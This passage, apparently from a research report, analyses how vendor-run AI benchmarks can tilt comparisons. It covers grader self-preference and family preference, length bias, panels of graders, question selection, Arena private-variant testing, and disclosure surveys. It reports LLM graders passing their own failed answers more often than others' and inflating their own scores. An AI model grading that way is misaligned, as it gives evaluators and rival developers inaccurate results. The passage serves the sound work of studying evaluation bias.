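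The matching was rough: GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, twice the margin for calling two answers equal. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed about 80% of the time with whether a pair was classified as equal or unequal. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, Claude will appear to underrate them even if its own scores are accurate.

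Yang and colleagues also intend the baseline to remove general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, but as they define it, it probably can't. It includes each pair of outside answers twice, with each answer designated once, so even a grader that always picks the longer answer would pick the designated one half the time. A model that writes long answers and also scores long answers highly would therefore count as favouring itself. The reason for the higher scores matters to anyone studying why graders behave as they do, but makes little difference to a rival vendor that loses points.

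### Graders and their relatives

A vendor's grader may also favour other models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open-weights models. Graders from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgments. No grader scored its own answers.

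The obvious way to measure family preference is to ask whether the Qwen grader supports Qwen answers more than it supports the others. By that measure, Qwen is heavily biased and Yi is not biased at all. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so even an impartial grader would produce that pattern. The sounder comparison takes one family's answers and asks whether they do better under their own family's grader than under the other three:

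| Family | Support from its own grader | Average support from the other three | Difference in points | Difference by the obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |

All four model families did better under their own grader. Two human annotators agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and controlling for those verdicts left this advantage about the same size.

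The graders were fairly small, old models, and they graded poorly. Their combined verdicts matched the human verdicts 57% of the time, while always guessing the most common verdict would have matched 42% of the time. In 55% of pairs, a grader changed its choice when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which makes any family preference look smaller. The effect was 21 points among pairs with stable verdicts, but that subset is not representative, so this is only a hint that the headline numbers may be too low.

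Familiarity may partly explain why graders prefer text from their own model family. A language model assigns a probability to each token it reads, and text from the grader's own family was about twice as predictable per token as text from other families. Adding predictability to the analysis reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since families may share habits that make text both more predictable and more highly rated.

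Company names don't reveal every relationship between models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that a grader favours models trained on data that it or a related model generated. Many developers train on the output of other companies' models. An OpenAI grader might therefore favour a startup's model trained on OpenAI output, even though the startup competes with OpenAI.

### Whether rubrics help

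A rubric should leave less room for bias, because the grader checks only whether an answer meets specific criteria, such as mentioning the risk of bleeding, rather than judging which answer is better overall. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with 12 models that served as both graders and test-takers. Pombal and Rei work at the health company Sword Health.

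Pombal and colleagues used three benchmarks, two of which have rubrics that a program can check. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with tests. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the grader wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the grader's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a grader wrongly passes 9% of its own failures and 6% of those from unrelated families, the ratio is 1.5.

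For the third benchmark, the original HealthBench, no program can check the answers. There, the majority verdict of five graders from different families served as the reference. The last column of this table shows how many points each grader added to its own HealthBench score relative to that reference, after removing the grader's general strictness or leniency:

| Grader | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, HealthBench | Own bonus, HealthBench |
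|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 | −1.1 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is partly a result of its accuracy as a grader. With 97% of its verdicts correct, the highest share of any grader there, it rarely passed other models' failures, so even a modest error rate on its own answers produces a large ratio. A strong model's mistakes may also be subtler and harder to catch. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers that were similarly hard to grade, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and to zero in the easiest. The IFEval figures are much less certain, and GPT-5's interval there runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

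In the IFEval tests, graders showed much less self-preference when using rubrics than when choosing between two answers, though this comparison left out the proprietary models. Rubrics did no better than asking for a single overall score. Letting the grader reason for longer didn't reduce self-preference either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio on IFEval rose from 0.98 at its default setting to about 1.6 with reasoning, although its overall accuracy improved.

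On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria that deduct points and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals, and weaker for instruction-following, which is easier to verify. HealthBench Professional also deducts points for errors, so an issuer can't assume that a detailed rubric removes self-preference.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 as a grader added 4.6 points to its own score and 2.0 to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which widened the gap by 2.6 points. In OpenAI's newer table, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points on HealthBench Professional, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. By a rough calculation, a bias of 2.6 points would be enough to reverse that order, but it would be far too small to explain the 12-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians over Claude.

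This is a reason to regrade the answers, but it can't be used to estimate the result, because the grader, the benchmark and the models are all different, and the reference was itself a panel of AI graders. GPT-5 also scored OpenAI's open-weights GPT-oss-120B about 1.5 points too low, so the bonus didn't extend to all of the company's models.

A correction for a grader's bias is hard to carry from one test to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, strongly favoured other models' answers in Yang and colleagues' comparisons, but it was too lenient with its own code on LiveCodeBench and slightly favoured itself on HealthBench. If Anthropic used it to grade a benchmark, someone would have to measure its bias on that benchmark.

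### Long answers and length adjustment

AI graders can also reward length for its own sake. *Play Favorites* (2025) lists this among their well-documented biases, along with self-preference and sensitivity to the order of answers. Vendors' models differ in how much they write, so a grader with this bias favors the model that writes the most, even if the grader comes from a different company.

The size of the length bias depends on the grader. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four graders and found the bias in all but one, Skywork. In Pombal and colleagues' data, graders were more lenient with their own answers when those answers were long, perhaps because long answers are harder to check. But length didn't account for family preference in Awuni and colleagues' tests, where controlling for length hardly changed the result.

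Issuers can adjust for answer length in two main ways. HealthBench Professional subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every character above 2,000. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, uses a statistical model to estimate what the verdicts would have been if both answers had been equally long. Either way, the issuer has to decide how much weight to give length, and that decision can change close results.

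Take two invented models on HealthBench Professional. Model A has a raw score of 68 and writes 4,000 characters per answer, while model B has a raw score of 64 and writes 2,500:

| Deduction per 500 extra characters | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 68.0 | 64.0 | A |
| 0.74 points (half of OpenAI's rate) | 65.1 | 63.3 | A |
| 1.47 points (OpenAI's rate) | 62.1 | 62.5 | B |

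At OpenAI's rate, B wins whether A's extra 1,500 characters are padding or useful advice. A rate that suits one grader may also be wrong for another, because a grader without a length bias needs no correction. An issuer that replaces its grader should therefore reconsider the adjustment.

Measuring length in characters is also a choice. The same advice takes far fewer characters in Chinese than in English, so a fixed limit of 2,000 characters on a multilingual test would be stricter for some languages than for others.

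### Disguised authors and panels of graders

If self-preference comes from recognising familiar text, disguising the text should reduce it. Pombal and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked nine open-weights graders to guess whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the answers they recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't.

Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that paraphrasing away all traces of style could reverse the effect. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports less bias after rewriting all answers in one style. Rewriting medical advice may remove or soften a warning, and the grader then scores an answer the model didn't give.

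Another approach is to change the grader's task. Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority verdict. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Much of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%.

The most common remedy is a panel of graders from several vendors. Google DeepMind uses one for FACTS Grounding, a benchmark released in 2024 that tests whether answers stick to a supplied document. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models each grade the answers, and the benchmark averages their scores. All three companies also have models competing on the benchmark, but none of them supplies the only grader.

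Averaging scores across graders dilutes self-preference but doesn't remove it. Suppose each of three graders adds 4.5 points to its own company's model and scores all others without bias. Each of the three models then gains 1.5 points on average. These bonuses cancel out when the three are compared with one another, but a company without a grader on the panel, such as xAI, is put at a 1.5-point disadvantage to all three. The bonuses also cancel out only if they are equal. If one grader scores its own family too low, as Claude did in Yang and colleagues' tests, its company is at a disadvantage to the other two.

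In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, using the majority verdict of a panel of five graders from different families reduced self-preference, but unevenly. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18, meaning the panel still passed GPT-5's failed tests about four times as often as those of unrelated models. Self-preference also fell clearly for the answers of three of the other four members. On IFEval, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Across 2,497 possible panels, the accuracy of the members mattered much more than the number of families they came from. Adding a weak grader just to represent another vendor may therefore do little good.

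A panel's main limitation is that its graders make some of the same mistakes. If three graders each wrongly pass 10% of bad answers, and their errors are independent, the majority wrongly passes only 2.8%. If they always err on the same answers, the majority wrongly passes 10%, which is no better than a single grader. Real panels fall between these extremes.

Pombal and colleagues found direct evidence of shared errors. They picked out criteria that every model's answer had failed, so any "met" verdict was a mistake. The five graders still agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kohli on this problem, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. If all the graders overrate confident writing, for example, adding more of them won't help a model that is careful to express doubt.

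The choice of graders can also change which model wins. Awuni and colleagues compared the verdicts of a balanced panel, which had one grader from each of the four families, with those of panels in which one grader was related to one of the two competitors. The outcome differed for 18.5% of the pairs. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2% and 13% of outcomes. An issuer that tries several panels before choosing one has another way to help its own model, intentionally or not.

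Still, a panel is cheap and usually better than a single grader from a competing vendor. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for GPT-5 and Gemini to score 2,000 answers, and they estimate that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Cost is therefore not a good reason to avoid having a second vendor's model grade 525 answers. An issuer still needs people or an answer key to catch errors that all AI graders share.

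### Questions chosen for being hard

Question selection alone can create a score gap between equally good models. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 450, only A is right on 150, only B is right on another 150, and both are wrong on 250. To make the test harder, the issuer gives 3.5 times as much weight to the questions A fails. OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations in HealthBench Professional by the same factor.

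| Result | Questions | Weight of each | Total weight | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 450 | 1 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Only A right | 150 | 1 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Only B right | 150 | 3.5 | 525 | 0 | 525 |
| Both wrong | 250 | 3.5 | 875 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 2,000 | 600 | 975 |

A now scores 600/2,000, or 30%, and B scores 975/2,000, or about 49%. The two models are equal, but their scores differ by about 19 points because the issuer used A to decide which questions were hard. If A is the issuer's own model, this selection puts it at a disadvantage.

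How much another model loses depends on how much its failures overlap with A's. Here are four models that all answer 60% of the original questions correctly:

| Model | Questions that it and A both get right | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 30% |
| A's successor, with many of the same weaknesses | 500 | 42.5% |
| B | 450 | 48.8% |
| C, whose failures are unrelated to A's | 360 | 60% |

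The successor model matters most for a real launch, because a vendor usually collects its questions with an older model and then tests a newer one. If training fixed the older model's weaknesses, the newer model may even have an advantage, because the test concentrates on what the vendor has just improved.

The same mechanism helps the issuer if it selects questions that a rival fails. Weighting toward the questions that B fails would give A 49% and B 30%. Quality checks can have a similar effect. An issuer that investigates every question its own model gets wrong will find the faulty answer keys that lowered that model's score. It will miss those that lowered only its rivals' scores, unless it investigates their failures too.

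Phang, Chen, Huang and Bowman studied this kind of selection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used 18 models to filter existing test sets, keeping the questions that were hard for each model. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models was unstable and depended heavily on which model did the filtering. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so more of the remaining questions had doubtful answers. In smaller tests on questions that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score fell most. The language models of 2021 were much weaker than today's, but choosing questions that a model gets wrong still lowers that model's score.

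If OpenAI selected HealthBench Professional's questions against its own models, this probably lowered GPT-5.4's score, while a GPT-5.4 grader may have raised it. The 1.1-point lead over Claude could therefore be too large or too small.

An issuer can undo a weighting if it has recorded the weights. In the example, counting each over-represented question at 1/3.5 of its weight returns both models' scores to 60%. This doesn't work for questions that the issuer has deleted, such as those that Google DeepMind's panel of five models always answered correctly. Filtering with a panel spreads the penalty across several vendors, but as with panels of graders, vendors outside the panel are treated differently from those inside. Here the outsiders probably benefit, because nobody searched for their models' weaknesses.

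### Questions written by competing models

Language models now write many benchmark questions, and a model may find questions written by its own family easier. Chen and Liu (2026) tested this in *SemVerBench* with questions about software version numbers, such as whether version 1.0.5 satisfies the requirement ">1". They took 60 questions from official test suites and 60 each from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which all received the same request for difficult questions. Pairs of independently written programs determined the correct answers, so no AI grader could favour a particular model.

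| Model | Own family's questions | Other families' questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.0% | 86.9% | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4% | 81.7% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

No model had a statistically significant advantage on its own family's questions. The only significant difference was that Gemini scored lower on its own family's questions, and with six models tested, one such result could easily be chance.

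Each family contributed only 60 questions, so this is weak evidence that no advantage exists. At these scores, the standard error of each difference is about 6 points, so an advantage would have to reach roughly 12 points to be significant. GPT-4.1's 10-point difference could be luck or a real advantage that the test was too small to confirm.

The comparison also has the flaw that Awuni and colleagues identified in studies of graders. It compares one model's results on different sets of questions, which may not be equally hard. If Gemini simply wrote the hardest questions, Gemini would do worse on its own family's questions, while the Claude and GPT models would do better on theirs, which is the pattern in the table. A better analysis would compare all six models on the questions from one family, as Awuni and colleagues did with answers. Chen and Liu recorded which model proposed each question,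 so they could run that analysis without testing any model again.

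## Surveys of published results and their disclosures

The experiments on settings, graders and questions show how an issuer could tilt a comparison. Researchers have also collected many published scores and reports to find out how often outsiders could check a comparison. Most of these concern ordinary benchmarks that developers quote in their announcements, so they are only indirect evidence about vendor-issued benchmarks.

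### A database of 100,000 scores

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe the largest collection, a database that in June 2026 held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results come from the logs of common test programs, from leaderboards and from direct contributions. These are the main findings:

| Finding | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|
| 96.5% of results lack a basic setting | 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
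| Developers' reports contain 0.0% of the basic settings, third parties' 16.6% | 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported |
| 98.2% of pairs have scores from only one party | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| 51.9% of comparable groups disagree | 94 of 181 groups with scores from several organisations |

The first finding uses a low standard, since a result can pass without its prompt, reasoning effort or number of attempts, all of which can change scores. For most benchmarks, a result passes if the database records both its temperature and its token limit. Tests of agents also need the harness, evaluation plan and evaluation limits. A result that lacks any required field fails. The token limit is missing for 95.6% of combinations and the temperature for 93.9%.

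However, a setting such as temperature may be missing from the database because nobody copied it from the developer's appendix, or because the provider does not let users set it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is not a census and that the results it omits probably differ from those it includes.

On average, 0.0% of the basic settings were recorded for developers' scores in the 180 pairs. With two settings per pair, a single recorded temperature would have raised that average to about 0.3%, and it is hard to believe that no developer published either setting for any of these results. Many third-party records probably came straight from test software, which logs settings automatically, while developers' scores came from announcements and tables. The gap between 0.0% and 16.6% is therefore good evidence that developers' settings are harder to find in a usable form, but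 weaker evidence that developers withhold them.

Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark has documentation for only three of the 28 fields it should cover, or 10.7%. Much of the documentation comes from automatically generated cards, which exist for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a card had documentation for an average of 93% of the fields, compared with 11% for those without one. The median is low mostly because two thirds of the benchmarks in the database have no card yet.

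### When several organisations test the same model

The 98.2% figure means only about 900 of the 49,865 pairs had scores from more than one party. Coverage is better for prominent models and tests. GPT-5's 213 results came from 19 organisations, and 166 of the 401 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam benchmark, had scores from at least two organisations. But the database has gaps even for prominent models and tests. It attributes GPT-5's FrontierMath score only to OpenAI, although Epoch AI runs that benchmark and publishes its own results for leading models.

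Scores that come only from the developer are most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. This is unfortunate because agents' scores depend heavily on the test software.

To measure disagreement, Reuel and colleagues grouped scores by model, benchmark and metric. They flagged a group if the highest and lowest scores reported by different organisations differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They flagged 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). They also report that 7.2% of all multi-party pairs had a flagged difference. The paper treats the two figures as equivalent, but they have different denominators. Most of the roughly 900 pairs probably had no comparable scores because the parties had reported different metrics or different parts of a benchmark. The 51.9% applies only to a small set of comparable scores, so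 it does not mean that half of all published scores are disputed.

Some of the flagged differences are probably due to chance. If a model gets about 70% of the questions right on a 198-question test, the scores from two runs will differ by more than 5 points about one time in five, assuming the runs correlate at 0.33, as in Miller's hypothetical benchmark. Groups with more than two organisations will exceed the threshold more often, because the highest and lowest of several scores lie further apart.

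Other differences may come from matching errors. In a manual check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software identified 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. If it confuses two benchmarks, it creates a false disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, the company Hugging Face reports a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these may be scores for two different models.

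In a third example, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. That range is far too wide to be due to chance on 500 problems, and anyone comparing GPT-5 with a rival could reach opposite conclusions depending on which score they used. Different settings could produce the gap, so it doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

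### Developers' scores and independent scores

A more direct test is to compare what developers say about their own models with what an independent tester gets. Epoch AI did this for eight models on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions that it also used to compare hosting providers. It chose the best model from each developer for which it had its own result:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
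|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so its row uses a third-party score that the company endorsed. For the other seven models, developers' scores were higher in six cases and averaged 1.1 points higher.

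Chance could easily explain this. No difference is larger than one standard error. If developers' scores were equally likely to fall on either side of Epoch AI's, at least six out of seven would be higher about one time in 16. The average gap has a standard error of about 1 point, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 3.1 points.

Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. That seems right for large exaggerations, but the test could not have detected small ones, because a single developer's score would have had to be about 5 points too high to count as significant. A paired comparison would probably have been more sensitive, although it would also have had to account for random variation in the developers' own runs.

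Some individual gaps are larger. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from 2023 in which Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8% on the exam benchmark MMLU and outside researchers got 65.2%, both using five worked examples in the prompt. One case can't show how common the problem is, particularly as people are more likely to write about a gap than a match.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for inflation by estimating each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks on which a leading laboratory had published at least one score and once from benchmarks on which none had. If laboratories tuned their models for the tests they advertise, or published only flattering results, the first estimate should be higher. It was, but by only 0.12 units on the paper's ability scale, and the difference was not statistically significant. The division is crude,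 because a benchmark belongs to the first group even if only one laboratory published a score on it once, which would dilute any effect.

These findings are mildly reassuring about how developers report their own models' results on tests that other people wrote. They provide little evidence about vendor-issued comparisons, where the vendor also chooses the questions and runs its competitors' models.

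### Missing scores and borrowed scores

Developers also decide which results to publish. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compiles 5,371 scores that developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, or 10.3% of the more than 52,000 possible scores. Even the published scores may not be comparable, since developers ran 38 of the 148 benchmarks in conflicting ways.

Most of the gaps are surely innocent, because nobody runs every model on every test and many of the benchmarks are newer than the models. But a bad result that a developer withheld would leave the same kind of gap. To test how much that could matter, Lin and Lin deleted three quarters of the scores from a nearly complete table of results for 30 models. The models moved an average of 3.7 places in the ranking when scores were deleted at random, and 5.0 places when high scores were much more likely to be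 kept. Selective publication made the ranking less reliable, but most of the error in this experiment came from having so few scores.

When developers compare their models with rivals, they often reuse published scores. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weights models and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Only eight reran the other models under one setup, and only eight included any third-party evaluation.

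A score borrowed from a rival's own report can be better for the rival than a rerun by the developer. The rival chose the settings and had an incentive to choose good ones, while the developer may run the model badly. But the borrowed score and the developer's own score then come from different conditions, so readers need to know which numbers the developer borrowed.

These counts are probably about right but need a human check. Two language models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements, while a script confirmed that each supporting quotation existed. The sample also leaves out proprietary models, and open models without a paper, which are presumably the worst documented.

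### What papers and model reports leave out

A benchmark's own paper should be the easiest place to find out how a test works. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored twelve well-known papers and their public code repositories in five areas. Each area earned 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Eight of the papers introduced tests of agents, and four introduced older tests with fixed questions, for which the harness area did not apply:

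| Area | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The harness requirement slightly raises the average for agent benchmarks, since 0.44 is above 0.38, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers it. The gap comes from the benchmark's version, the cost and the record of failures. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of its runs or gave a fixed identifier for the software environment, so someone who repeats the test later may unknowingly use a different environment.

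One auditor assigned all the scores in a single pass, and some are debatable. For example, AgentBench got 1 for inference settings and SWE-bench got 0.5, although both papers stated the decoding method and the number of attempts, and neither named the software that ran the open models. For two other papers, the auditor had only the abstract and the repository. A second auditor's scores might move the averages a little, but probably not enough to close a gap of 0.28.

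The audit doesn't separate papers by who wrote them. Among the four older benchmarks, OpenAI's HumanEval scored 0.75 and its GSM8K scored 0.50, Google's MBPP scored 0.88, and MMLU, a university project, scored 0.50. Among the agent benchmarks, OpenAI's MLE-bench scored 0.30, somewhat below average. These are too few papers to show whether vendors disclose more or less than academics. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also wanted to include OpenAI's announcement of SWE-bench Verified, but could not open the page.

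They found no false statements in the twelve papers, and every zero was for an omission. A paper with a low score may still describe a careful experiment whose authors didn't think to report the details.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that 91.2% of the papers it audited, all of which use AI graders, name the grader model. Across the 60 results that could be converted to a scale from 0 to 5, the median reported improvement is 0.28 points, which is smaller than the measurement error in any of the paper's own tests. This comparison is rough because published studies usually use more questions than those tests did, which makes their error smaller. Even so, many of the claimed improvements seem to be about as large as the measurement error.

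Vendors' reports on new models also omit a lot, even about safety tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full account of how the company got the best performance from the model, or a description of what results would have changed its conclusions.

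The companies could have improved their reports by adopting one another's disclosures. For a test of virology skills, Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

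The virology test also shows how an omitted detail can hide a difference between two models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on questions with a single correct choice. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder format in which the models had to pick out every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this isn't a case of concealment. But the report didn't warn readers that the easier format might hide progress.

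At least two researchers discussed each rating, and the team sent its assessments to the companies for comment. The sample is small and now old, and companies have security reasons to withhold information on its subject. The team also picked companies that were already among the most open, so others probably disclosed less.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating.

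For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected contests between models on Chatbot Arena from January to March 2025 and tracked the unreleased models among them. Meta had tested 27 private variants before launching its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the site's separate image ranking. Google had tested 10. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

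Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the site, and they say so in the paper. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but their basic argument rests on arithmetic.

Suppose a model's test score is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half. A developer that enters the model once gets the right score on average. If it enters two identical copies and publishes the better result, that result is 10 points too low only when both copies score too low, which happens a quarter of the time. The published score is therefore 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points too high on average.

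More copies make the error larger. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 10 points, the best of several identical copies will on average score this much above their true level:

| Copies tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to the site itself. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

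The platform, now called Arena, objected that the intervals around the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because picking the better of two scores turns noise into an advantage. The standard error of 10 in the table comes from those intervals, which were about 20 points either way.

Arena had a stronger objection to the size of the effect. In one place the paper's simulation suggests a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena pointed out that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and that this assumption did not come from the site's data. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. By the same arithmetic as in the table, that corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points, which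 is plausible once each variant has collected more votes. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the noise, and Arena's figure is probably closer for variants with many votes.

Arena also argued that the advantage disappears after release, as new votes come in that played no part in the selection. This should be true of the part due to luck, although companies announce their rankings at launch, before most of those votes exist. If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real and will last. Arena considers that part a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, and users benefit too if the developer then releases that model.

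Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on the leaderboard and released a different version for download. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public. Maverick also had the largest gap in Epoch AI's GPQA comparison, at 2.8 points, but a gap of that size could be due to chance and gives no reason to suspect a similar substitution there.

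The two sides also dispute whether large companies got special treatment. Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. In Singh and colleagues' data, a few large companies account for most of the private tests. Both could be right, since a rule that is open to everyone still favours companies with many variants to test.

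In its reply, Arena said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, mark the models it had retired, and label some scores "provisional". If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, its released model's score would carry that label until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The label addresses the part of the gain that comes from luck. Arena did not accept the main recommendation, that it should publish every variant's score permanently, and said it would continue to publish results only for publicly available models.

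Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the questions visitors typed into Arena. When they trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test had only 500 fixed questions and an AI grader, so the result may not apply to its own rankings. The result is still a warning about vendor-issued benchmarks, because their questions are also fixed and the issuer has all of them.

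An issuer can try many candidate models on its benchmark before launch, while each rival appears in the table once. The standard error on HealthBench Professional is about 2.3 points. If OpenAI had tested ten equally good candidates whose scores correlated at 0.5, the highest score would have exceeded the average by about 2.5 points, or by 1.6 if they correlated at 0.8. Either gap is larger than GPT-5.4's 1.1-point lead over Claude. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose a model this way, but any such advantage would persist because the benchmark gets no new questions after launch, whereas Chatbot Arena keeps collecting new votes.

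### The scores vendors give their rivals

None of these surveys compares a vendor's runs of its rivals' models with its runs of its own, although this comparison matters most for a vendor-issued benchmark. The usual labels also obscure it. Reuel and colleagues call a score first-party if it comes from the model's developer. By that definition, OpenAI's score for Claude is not first-party, although OpenAI competes with Anthropic.

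A better survey would need each vendor's scores for its own and rival models, and an independent run of the same models. Suppose a vendor reports 80 for its own model and 74 for a rival's, and an independent tester gets 79 and 76. The vendor's model leads by 6 points in the vendor's runs but by only 3 in the independent ones. In one table, that difference could be chance. If it appeared across dozens of vendors' tables, it would be strong evidence that vendors' comparisons favor their own models, though not that vendors intend this.

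Artificial Analysis reruns HealthBench Professional with OpenAI's own grader. For model versions that appear in both its table and OpenAI's, a consistent difference in scores would suggest a difference in how OpenAI ran the models rather than how it graded them.

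## Evidence from computer hardware and drug trials

Processor makers and drug companies were comparing their products with competitors' long before AI companies did. Both industries have had time to learn how a company can bias a comparison in its own favor, and to try remedies.

### A compiler that treated processors differently

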